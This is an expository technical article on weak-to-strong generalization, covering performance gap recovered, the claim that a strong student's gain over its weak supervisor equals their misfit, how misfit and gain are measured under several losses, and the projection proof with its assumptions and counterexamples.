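# Does disagreement with a weak supervisor predict how much a strong model improves on it?

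## The weak-to-strong experiment and the claim that gain equals misfit

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable model (the strong student) to become more accurate than the weaker model whose answers it learned from (the weak supervisor). For example, a small language model might label several thousand yes-or-no questions, getting many of them wrong, and a much larger model might then be trained for the task on those labels alone, as though they were correct. When both models are scored against the true answers, the larger one usually does better.

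Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term "weak-to-strong generalization" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023. They wanted to study how humans could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. They had no such systems, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the smarter system. A theory published in 2024 related the large model's improvement over the small one to the disagreement that remains between them after training. Anyone with both models can compute that disagreement without knowing the correct answers.

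### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

The experiment starts with two pretrained models, one small and one large, which have already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on one task. The experimenter picks a task with known true answers, which are needed to score the result, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Fine-tune the small model on one half of the data, with true labels. This produces the weak supervisor.
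2. Let the supervisor predict the answers for the other half, which it has never seen. These predictions are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the large model on that second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. This produces the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.
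5. Test supervisor, student and ceiling model on fresh examples, and score all three against the truth.

The split between the halves matters because a supervisor labelling its own training examples would partly repeat true labels it had memorised. The student would then get better supervision than a weak model can really give.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and a pretraining dataset. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The first set of tasks was 22 standard language benchmarks on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. The team converted them into yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing scores 50%. The weak labels for these tasks were probabilities, so if a supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0.7, the student was trained towards 0.7 rather than 1.

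In the chess task, the model had to name the best first move in a puzzle from the website Lichess. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, then labelled another 50,000 for the student, this time giving only the move it rated most likely. The test set had 5,000 more. The remaining task was reward modelling, a step in training chatbots. The model is given a conversation with two candidate replies and predicts which one a human rater preferred. The data came from OpenAI's own comparisons for ChatGPT.

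Students trained with plain fine-tuning outperformed their supervisors in virtually every combination of task and model size, though the margin varied a great deal.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

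Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70%, and the ceiling model 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points and the student has closed 10 of them, so PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, one that does as well as if it had trained on the correct labels scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

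On the language tasks, students recovered more than a fifth of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, PGR ranged from about zero under the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when the two models were close in size. Reward modelling had the worst results, with a typical PGR of about 0.1.

PGR differs from the gain, which is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, and the two can rank students in opposite orders. In one of their smaller experiments, for example, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two more modern vision models. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second student gained more (7.6 points against 4.1) but had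 a lower PGR (0.42 against 0.58) because its ceiling was higher. The theory of misfit concerns the gain and has no term for the ceiling, so even a correct prediction of the gain would not show how much of the strong model's ability had gone unused.

Researchers still use the procedure and the score. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion in judging chat replies. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to a production-scale model, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. A high PGR on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about the next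 one. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the true labels, help that a real weak supervisor would not have.

### Frozen training and full fine-tuning

Step 3 does not specify which parts of the strong model the training may change, and much of the later disagreement about misfit depends on this choice.

A neural network processes its input in layers. By the last layers, it has turned a sentence or an image into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. One number might track the sentiment of a sentence, though most have no such simple meaning. A small final layer, the head, converts the list into a prediction, usually by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results.

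In frozen training, the pretrained representation stays fixed and only the weights in the head change, so the student can combine its existing features but cannot make new ones. In full fine-tuning, every parameter may change, so the features also shift to suit the task. Burns and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their main results. They used frozen training for the AlexNet experiment and for a separate set of runs on the language tasks, which showed similar trends at lower accuracy.

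Whether a student is trained on frozen features or fully fine-tuned affects how closely it can copy its supervisor. With frozen features, the student cannot learn a mistake that no weighted sum of those features can reproduce, however long it trains. A fully fine-tuned student can change its features to fit that mistake too.

Frozen training, however, cannot improve the model's features. On a subset of the language tasks, with true labels, Burns and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 72% for a head on frozen features and 82% for full fine-tuning. The frozen features evidently did not contain the whole solution in a form that a weighted sum could pick out. When the team first fine-tuned the full model on weak labels and then trained a new head on true ones, accuracy was 78%, so even flawed labels had improved the features.

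### The claim

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) claims that a strong student improves on its weak supervisor by about as much as it still disagrees with that supervisor after training. This remaining disagreement, called the misfit, is the average discrepancy between the two models' outputs on fresh examples, measured on the same scale as the errors. If the supervisor's error is 1.0 and the misfit is 0.3, the student's error should be about 0.7.

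Charikar and colleagues prove only that the gain is at least the misfit, so the student's error in the example is at most 0.7. In their experiments, the gain matched the misfit "more or less exactly". The proof applies to regression, where the answer is a number such as the solubility of a molecule, and in the standard case to a student with a frozen representation and a linear head. In its simplest form, it also assumes that some setting of the head would reproduce the true answers.

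In their explanation, the supervisor's labels mix knowledge of the task with the supervisor's errors. The student has richer features, so it can express the task easily but the errors only in part. They compare the student to a multilingual person learning Italian, who can draw on Spanish and French, while a monolingual person has only English. On this account, the misfit measures the "erroneous knowledge" that the student did not take over, and the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by that amount.

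This result seems strange because training on weak labels only reduces the discrepancy between the student's outputs and the supervisor's. On this theory, the discrepancy left after training is the student's improvement, so a student that matched its supervisor perfectly would be no better than it. Practitioners would normally take a large remaining discrepancy as a sign that training had gone badly. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, describe a trade-off in which the student must fit the weak labels, its only source of information about the task, yet a larger misfit can indicate a larger gain.

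Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a student could differ from its supervisor because it corrected a mistake or because it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Random noise in the student's outputs would raise the misfit and make the student worse.

So the claim cannot hold for just any leftover disagreement. The theorem concerns a student that has fitted the weak labels as closely as its features permit. Burns and colleagues expected that a student with unlimited training data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR of zero. That is reasonable for a model that can change all its parameters, but it can fail for a frozen student. Some of the supervisor's errors may be impossible for any head to reproduce, and the misfit then stays above zero however much data the student has. The basic theorem covers this kind of misfit, but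 it gives no guarantee for a student that differs from its supervisor because someone stopped the training early.

### An older use of disagreement

Researchers had used disagreement between classifiers to make up for missing labels long before this. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training, in which two classifiers look at different parts of the same example and label new examples for each other. To sort web pages, one classifier might use the text on the page and the other the text of the links that point to it. In 2001 Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester showed in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that the disagreement between two such classifiers on unlabelled data bounds their errors. They assumed that the two parts are independent once the true label is fixed. The classifiers then have only the true label in common, so if they agree most of the time, both must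 track it closely.

Low disagreement is a good sign in co-training, while the misfit theory links high disagreement to greater improvement. The two do not contradict each other, because a strong student usually reads the same input as its supervisor and has trained on the supervisor's mistakes. There is therefore no reason to expect their errors to be independent, and agreement may only mean that the student copied the supervisor.

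Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, come closer to the misfit idea. They prove that two classifiers that teach each other can both improve if their disagreement is large enough relative to their errors. Disagreement matters because one classifier can correct another only on examples where the two differ. Charikar and colleagues cite both results as closely related to their own.

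### Why a forecast would be useful

The experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which humans cannot check the strong model's answers. In that situation, steps 4 and 5 of the procedure are impossible because nobody can train a ceiling model or compute the gain or the PGR. Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether one could reliably estimate a student's error without labels.

Misfit looks like a partial answer. Computing it requires only unlabelled inputs and both models' outputs on them. Charikar and colleagues suggest using it to predict how much a student has improved on its supervisor, and to choose among students trained by different supervisors. But even a perfect prediction of the gain gives only the difference between the supervisor's error and the student's. Calculating the student's own error still requires knowing the supervisor's.

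The forecast also depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) recover an exact equality between gain and misfit for a single supervisor when the student's features can express the truth. They then show that unless we know the features can do this, no amount of unlabelled data can determine even whether the gain is positive. Their proof constructs two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, in which only the truth differs. For one of the supervisors, the misfit, measured as a mean squared difference, is 1 in both situations, but the student's gain over that supervisor is 3 in one and −1 in the other.

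## How misfit and gain are measured

To test whether gain matches misfit, Charikar and colleagues average the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit for each trained student. All three averages depend on the measure of difference between two outputs, and a student can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

### The recipe

1. Take a fresh sample of inputs, with true labels, that neither model saw in training.
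2. Run the supervisor and the student on every input.
3. With one measure of discrepancy, average the supervisor's distance from the truth, the student's distance from the truth, and the student's distance from the supervisor.
4. Subtract the student's error from the supervisor's. The result is the gain.
5. Plot the gain against the misfit as a single point, then repeat for other tasks or other supervisors.

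In their synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues did this for 100 tasks with 2,000 fresh inputs each. They put the gain on the vertical axis, so a student whose gain equals its misfit lies on the diagonal and one that gained more lies above it. Some later plots swap the axes. For example, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain on the horizontal axis, so a student that gained more than its misfit lies below the diagonal.

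Points can also fall near the diagonal for a trivial reason. If a student's outputs are almost perfect, its misfit, or squared distance from the supervisor, is close to the supervisor's error. Its gain is also close to the supervisor's error, since the student has hardly any error of its own to subtract. Gain and misfit are then nearly equal however the student became accurate. The plot is a harder test when the students still make substantial errors.

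### Formulas for misfit and gain

Here $w$ is the supervisor's output on an input, $s$ is the student's output, and $y$ is the truth. In regression, all three are real numbers. For a yes-or-no question, $w$ and $s$ are the probabilities the models give to "yes", and $y$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the fresh sample.

With squared error, the formulas are

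$$\text{misfit} = \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2], \qquad \text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[(w-y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2].$$

Multiplying out the squares in the gain gives

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[w^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,(w-s)].$$

The first two terms can be computed from the models' outputs alone, but the last one depends on the ground truth. Li and Cai use this split to identify what unlabelled data cannot supply. In their two situations, which have gains of 3 and −1, only the last term differs.

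Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The corresponding way to compare two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes-or-no question, with natural logarithms, it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

With more possible answers, the sum has one such term for each. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal, but it changes if $p$ and $q$ trade places, so there are two versions of the misfit:

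$$\text{forward misfit} = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)], \qquad \text{reverse misfit} = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(s\,\|\,w)].$$

Standard training minimises the forward KL divergence. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) uses the reverse KL divergence because its proof requires the student's output as the first argument.

The gain is the supervisor's average cross-entropy minus the student's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, reduce it to one expression, which for two answers is

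$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\ln\frac{s}{w} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-w}\right].$$

The gain on each question is the logarithm of the factor by which the student raised the probability of the right answer. It is negative if the student lowered that probability.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between the weak label and the student's output. It equals the misfit, measured as forward KL, plus the label's entropy, which measures how uncertain the label is. A label of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67, so a student that copied it perfectly would have a loss of 0.67 but a misfit of zero. The gain doesn't need a similar correction because the entropy of the truth appears in both models' errors and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

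For hard answers, each model picks its most probable option. The misfit is then the disagreement rate $D$, the share of questions on which the two picks differ. The gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's.

### A worked example

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the student gives it 0.9, and the right answer is "yes".

| Measure | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
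| Squared error | (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 | 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15 |
| Forward KL | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31 | ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 |
| Reverse KL | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23 | ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 |
| Hard answers | 0 | 0 |

If the right answer had been "no", every misfit in the table would be the same, but the cross-entropy gain would be ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39. The theory concerns averages, which can be illustrated with a large batch of questions on which the models give these same two outputs. If "yes" is right for 90% of them, as the student's output implies, the average gain is 0.23, which equals the reverse misfit. If "yes" is right for only 60%, as the weak label implies, the student loses an average of 0.31, which equals the forward misfit. The average gain is zero when "yes" is right for about 77% of the questions.

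The order of the arguments matters for the errors as well as the misfit. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations*, Yao and colleagues put the truth first in the error when they test reverse KL, but the model's output first when they test forward KL. The "gain" in their forward plots is therefore a different quantity from the cross-entropy gain. They could compute it because their synthetic targets were positive. With ordinary right-or-wrong labels, the error with the model's output first is infinite whenever the model gives a wrong answer any probability.

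### A lower loss without a higher accuracy

In the worked example, the student's cross-entropy improved by 0.41 but its accuracy did not change, because both models answer "yes". Conversely, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 and the student gives it 0.51, their answers differ, but the KL misfit is only about 0.0008.

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still have a higher loss. Suppose a supervisor on a task with two possible answers always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its average cross-entropy is 0.67. A student that is right 70% of the time but always 99% confident has an average cross-entropy of 1.39, about twice as high, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

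Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to rise with misfit in practice, since lower loss usually comes with higher accuracy, but they note that no theorem guarantees it. Their experiments on four language datasets mostly fit this expectation. With larger students, misfit rose and test loss fell on all four datasets, while accuracy held steady or rose on three. An experiment showing that misfit matches the reduction in loss therefore doesn't establish how much accuracy improves, which is often what people care about.

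### The accounting rule for two-answer tasks

For accuracy on a two-answer task, a simple rule gives the exact relation between disagreement and gain. Whenever the models disagree, one of them must be right and the other wrong. Let $q$ be the share of disagreements in which the student is right. The student then wins $Dq$ of all questions from the supervisor and loses $D(1-q)$, so

$$\text{accuracy gain} = Dq - D(1-q) = D(2q-1).$$

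Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate and a student disagrees with it on 12 of every 100 questions. If the student is right on 10 of those 12 and the supervisor is right on the other 2, then $q$ is about 0.83, the gain is 8 percentage points and the student's accuracy is 78%. If each is right on 6, the disagreement rate is still 12%, but $q$ is 0.5 and the gain is zero.

The gain equals the disagreement only when $q = 1$, which means that every change the student made was a correction. When answers are hard (0 or 1), the squared misfit is the disagreement rate and the squared error is the share of wrong answers, so a gain at least as large as the misfit would mean that the student never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it assumes convexity, and the student cannot answer with the average of a "yes" and a "no".

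The rule also implies that the accuracy gain lies between $-D$ and $D$, a bound that can be computed without labels. The student in the example therefore has an accuracy between 58% and 82%. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses the same fact to bound one model's error from that of another model that rarely disagrees with it. Similarly, for KL loss, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's error differs from the supervisor's, in either direction, by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. A large gain therefore requires a large misfit, but a large misfit can also accompany a large decline in performance.

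Accuracy alone also doesn't determine how often two models disagree, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out. The paper proves that they disagree on at most the sum of their error rates. A student at 78% gains 8 points on a supervisor at 70%, but the two might disagree on as few as 8% of questions, if the student only changed wrong answers to right ones, or as many as 52%, if they never err on the same question.

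Calculating $q$ requires true labels only for the questions on which the models disagree. With 1,000 questions and a 12% disagreement rate, that means labeling 120 questions.

If a student disagrees with its supervisor less often than the supervisor is wrong, it must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes, so checking for this requires only the disagreement rate and the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In the example, the supervisor is wrong on 30% of the questions and the student disagrees with it on 12%, so the student must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 18% of the questions.

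### More than two answers

When a question has several possible answers, both models can be wrong and still disagree. A chess position might have thirty legal moves, and two models can easily choose different bad ones. Let $c$ be the share of all questions on which this happens. If $q$ is still the share of all disagreements in which the student is right, the rule becomes

$$\text{accuracy gain} = D(2q-1) + c.$$

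Suppose again that $D$ is 12%, but only the student is right on 6 percentage points, only the supervisor is right on 2, and both are wrong with different answers on the other 4. Then $q$ is 0.5, so the two-answer rule would give a gain of zero, but the real gain is 4 points. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) also separates disagreements between models that vote together into those where one model is right and those where both are wrong.

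When a task has more than two possible answers, the gain cannot exceed the disagreement rate $D$, but some disagreements do not affect accuracy. Replacing one wrong answer with another raises the misfit without changing the gain, so disagreement rates from tasks with different numbers of answers are not directly comparable. Comparisons between model pairs also need to adjust for how often two models with given accuracies would agree by chance.

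### Which examples to use, and when to measure

The evaluation sample must exclude both models' training examples. The supervisor may have memorised true answers from its training set, which would make its error look too small. The student may have memorised weak labels from its training set, including the wrong ones, which would make the misfit look too small. A large enough student could reach zero misfit on its training examples and still differ from the supervisor on new ones.

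Yao and colleagues divided a dataset of paired chatbot replies into three sets of 4,000, one for training on true labels, one for weak supervision and one for testing. Burns and colleagues had the supervisor label the test inputs as well, so that they could measure how often the strong model agreed with it on those inputs.

Both models should answer the same test questions. With 2,000 questions and a disagreement rate of 12%, an accuracy gain of 8 points has a standard error of about 0.75 points. If each model answered a separate set of 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, because the questions on which the models agree would no longer cancel out. Measuring misfit doesn't require true labels, so researchers can estimate it on a much larger sample. Li and Cai's analysis uses one sample to fit the student, another of unlabelled inputs to compare predictions, and a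 third with true labels for the terms that involve the truth.

It matters when misfit is measured, because a student that has learned nothing has a large misfit. On a two-answer task, a student that guesses at random disagrees with a 70% accurate supervisor half the time. It is right in only 30% of those disagreements, so its gain is 0.5 × (2 × 0.3 − 1), or −20 points. As the student learns the task, its misfit falls and its accuracy rises, so at this stage a larger misfit goes with a smaller gain. The theorem does not cover a half-trained student.

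It is less clear when to stop training a student that can learn to copy its supervisor. Yao and colleagues reduced misfit by training several students for more and more passes through the weak labels, and accuracy fell too. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2, which had an accuracy of 90.95%. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping when true accuracy was highest would have given a typical PGR 0.15 higher than training to the end, and 0.10 higher than stopping according to held-out weak labels, the method they used. However, finding that best stopping point requires true labels. A fair test of whether misfit predicts gain therefore measures both on the same version of the student, and chooses that version without using true labels.

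### Soft and hard weak labels

A soft label keeps the supervisor's probability, such as 0.6, while a hard label keeps only its answer. With soft labels, some of the misfit may reflect only a difference in confidence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that when a student has finished training on forward KL, its entropy exceeds its teacher's by exactly the misfit, because rescaling the student's confidence can no longer reduce the loss. For a trained head, this equality holds on average over the training inputs. A student could therefore give all the same answers as its supervisor and still have a sizeable forward misfit because it is less confident. The paper finds no equally general result for reverse KL.

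Switching to hard labels can change both the misfit and the gain, even if neither model changes. In the worked example, rounding the weak label from 0.6 to 1 reduces the supervisor's squared error to zero. The misfit drops from 0.09 to 0.01, and the gain falls from 0.15 to −0.01. If the right answer is "no", the same rounding raises the gain from −0.45 to 0.19, because the supervisor's wrong label is now treated as fully confident.

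Hard labels cause more trouble for KL. The forward misfit in the example is still finite, at −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, but the reverse misfit is infinite because the student gives a 10% chance to an answer that the label puts at zero. The supervisor's cross-entropy is also infinite if it makes a single mistake, which makes the measured gain unusable. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues avoid this by requiring every probability to be above zero. A researcher can train the student on hard labels and then measure misfit against the supervisor's original probabilities, but the theorem does not apply to that misfit because training did not minimise it.

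## Why gain should equal misfit: the projection argument and its assumptions

With squared error, the link between gain and misfit is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The supervisor, the student and the truth are the corners of a triangle, and the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit are the squares of its sides. Under the assumptions of Charikar and colleagues, training on weak labels makes the angle at the student's corner at least 90 degrees. The supervisor's error is the square of the side opposite that corner, so it is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

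### Outputs as points in space

Suppose there were only three possible inputs. A model's outputs on them would be three numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. The squared distance between two models' points is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs, which is three times their mean squared difference. With more inputs the space has more dimensions, but Pythagoras's theorem still holds.

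The functions that a student can learn form a region of this space. If the representation is frozen, these are the functions that a head can compute from it. Training on weak labels moves the student towards the point in the region closest to the supervisor, which is called the projection of the supervisor onto the region.

Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues makes three assumptions about the region and the training:

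- Convexity: the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the student can learn two functions, it can also learn the one that outputs 30% of the first plus 70% of the second on every input. Linear heads meet this condition, because averaging their weights averages their outputs.
- Realizability: the truth lies in the region, so some setting of the head reproduces it on every input.
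- Reaching the minimum: the student is the closest point of the region to the supervisor, with distance averaged over all inputs and not only over a training sample.

The theorem then guarantees that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. It assumes nothing about the supervisor, whose labels could be arbitrarily bad. But a bad supervisor may produce no gain. For example, if it labels every input zero, a linear head can copy it by setting all its weights to zero, so misfit and gain are both zero.

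### The exact identity

As before, $w$, $s$ and $y$ are the supervisor's output, the student's output and the truth. The supervisor's distance from the truth splits into two steps, $w-y=(w-s)+(s-y)$. Squaring both sides, averaging and subtracting the student's error gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)].$$

This is algebra, so it holds for any supervisor and student, however they were trained. The factor $s-w$ is the change the student made to the supervisor's answer, and $y-s$ is the change still needed to reach the correct answer. If the two usually have the same sign, the student moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the gain exceeds the misfit. If they usually have opposite signs, the student went too far or moved the wrong way.

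The last term is the cross term. In the earlier example, where the supervisor's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.9, it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06 if "yes" is right and −2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.54 if "no" is right. The change in the cross term accounts for the whole difference between the two gains.

### Proof of Theorem 1

The proof consists of showing that the cross term cannot be negative.

1. Draw a straight line from the student to the truth. Realizability puts the truth in the region, and convexity then puts the whole line there. The point a fraction $t$ of the way along it is $s+t(y-s)$.
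2. The student is the closest point of the region to the supervisor, so no point on this line is closer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s+t(y-s)-w)^2\big] \ge \mathbb{E}[(s-w)^2].$$

3. Multiply out the left side, subtract the misfit from both sides and divide by $t$:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)] + t\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)^2] \ge 0.$$

4. Let $t$ shrink to zero. The second term disappears, so the first, which is the cross term, is at least zero. By the identity, the gain is at least the misfit.

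If the cross term were negative, moving the student slightly towards the truth would also bring it closer to the weak labels, so training would not have finished. Charikar and colleagues describe any misfit in this setting as "in the correct direction".

Without convexity, the small step may be impossible. Suppose there is one input and the student can output only 0 or 3. The truth is 3 and the weak label is 1.4. The student picks 0, which is slightly closer to the label, so its error is 9 while the supervisor's is 2.56. The misfit is 1.96, but the gain is −6.44. The theorem's conclusion fails even though realizability holds and the student has reached the minimum. If the student could also output 0.1, it could move from 0 towards the label, and so towards the truth.

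The same proof works for other measures of discrepancy that obey a suitable form of Pythagoras's theorem, which is how Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend it to KL divergence.

### Why a linear head gives equality

The theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least the misfit, but the first experiments found the two nearly equal. A linear head explains the difference. If its weights can take any values, its region is flat and has no edges, like a plane that extends forever. The line from the truth to the student therefore stays in the region when it continues past the student, so $t$ in the proof can also be negative. Dividing by a negative $t$ reverses the inequality in step 3, and the cross term then has to be at most zero as well as at least zero. It is exactly zero, and

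$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit}.$$

The triangle has a right angle at the student's corner, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. On a plot of gain against misfit, such students should lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error.

The gain can exceed the misfit when the region has an edge. Suppose a limit on the weights keeps a student's output between 0 and 1 on a single input. The weak label is 2 and the truth is 0.5. Because of the limit, the student learns 1, the closest it can get to the label. Using squared differences, the misfit between student and label is 1. The label's error is 2.25 and the student's is 0.25, so the gain is 2.

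Equality also requires the student to be the actual projection. Many training methods instead shrink the student's outputs, by penalizing large weights (ridge regression) or stopping early. Li and Cai prove that among students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, only projections make the cross term vanish for every possible truth and supervisor. In their counterexample, the truth is 1, which is realizable, and the student outputs half of whatever label it receives. A weak label of 2 produces a perfect student, with gain and misfit both equal to 1, because the shrinkage cancels the supervisor's overestimate. A correct label of 1 produces a student output of 0.5, with a misfit of 0.25 and a gain of −0.25.

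Fortunately, anyone can check for this problem without true labels. The cross term splits into two parts:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-s)(s-w)] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[s(w-s)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y(w-s)].$$

The first part depends only on the models' outputs. It is zero for an unrestricted linear head at the minimum, because otherwise scaling all the weights up or down would improve the fit to the weak labels. A value far from zero on fresh inputs means that the student is not the projection, though a value of zero does not prove that it is. The second part, as before, cannot be computed from unlabelled data, but it is also zero under realizability.

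### When the head cannot express the truth

Frozen features rarely contain everything that matters for a task. To see what happens to the gain without realizability, keep the unrestricted linear head and split both the truth and the weak labels into a part that the head can fit and a remainder:

$$y=p+r, \qquad w=s+u.$$

Here $p$ is the function a head would learn from unlimited true labels, which is the strong ceiling's output, and $r$ is the part of the truth that the head cannot fit. The student $s$ is the head's closest fit to the weak labels, and $u$ is the part of those labels that $s$ does not fit. The misfit is therefore $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$.

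Because $s$ and $p$ are projections onto a flat region, both remainders are perpendicular to it, so the average product of $u$ or $r$ with any function that the head can compute is zero. Substituting the two splits into the identity gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(p-s)\,u] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r\,u].$$

The head can compute $p-s$, since it is the difference between two functions that the head can compute. The middle term is therefore zero, which leaves

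$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r\,u].$$

The last term measures how far the supervisor's judgements agree with the truth in the part that the student cannot fit. For example, a supervisor might grade essays partly on spelling, while the student's frozen features carry no information about spelling. The student drops the supervisor's judgements about spelling because it cannot reproduce them. This makes it better than the supervisor if those judgements were wrong and worse if they were right, but the misfit is equally large in both cases.

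For example, suppose there are three coordinates, the head can fit only the first two, and errors are sums of squares. The weak labels are (1, 1, 2). The student learns (1, 1, 0), so $u$ is (0, 0, 2) and the misfit is 4. The table gives the results for four possible truths.

| Truth | Unfittable part $r$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | 1 + 0 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | +8 |
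| (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | +4 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 | −4 |

The gain equals the misfit only for the truth (2, 1, 0), which is the only realizable one. The supervisor and student have identical outputs in all four rows, so someone without true labels could not tell the rows apart. The two situations that Li and Cai construct work in the same way. Their gains are 3 and −1 because the unfittable part of the truth has the opposite sign in each.

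The first coordinate does not affect the gain. The supervisor's answer there is 1 when the truth is 2, and the student copies the mistake because its head can fit it. Both models pay for it equally. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the same split of the student's error for linear heads with little regularization. One part is its distance from the strong ceiling, which comes from copied mistakes, and the other is the ceiling's own error. In the notation here,

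$$\text{student's error} = \mathbb{E}[(s-p)^2] + \mathbb{E}[r^2], \qquad \text{supervisor's error} = \mathbb{E}[(s-p)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(u-r)^2].$$

Subtracting gives another form of the gain, which Li and Cai also prove:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[(u-r)^2] - \mathbb{E}[r^2].$$

The first term is the part of the supervisor's error that the head cannot fit, and the second is the strong ceiling's error. The student improves on its supervisor only if it avoids more error than the limits of its own features introduce. The student can therefore be worse than its supervisor by at most the ceiling's error. This worst case occurs when the truth is (2, 1, 2), where the ceiling's error is 4 and the gain is −4.

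### How much unfittable truth is too much

If $\varepsilon$ is the ceiling's error, $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the gain can be from the misfit:

$$\text{misfit} - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{misfit}} \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; \text{misfit} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{misfit}}.$$

Li and Cai derive the same range by assuming a limit on the size of the part of the truth that the strong model can't fit, and they show that no narrower range is possible without further information. The gain is always positive when the misfit is more than four times the ceiling's error. With the truth (2, 1, 1), the misfit is exactly four times the ceiling's error, and the gain is zero.

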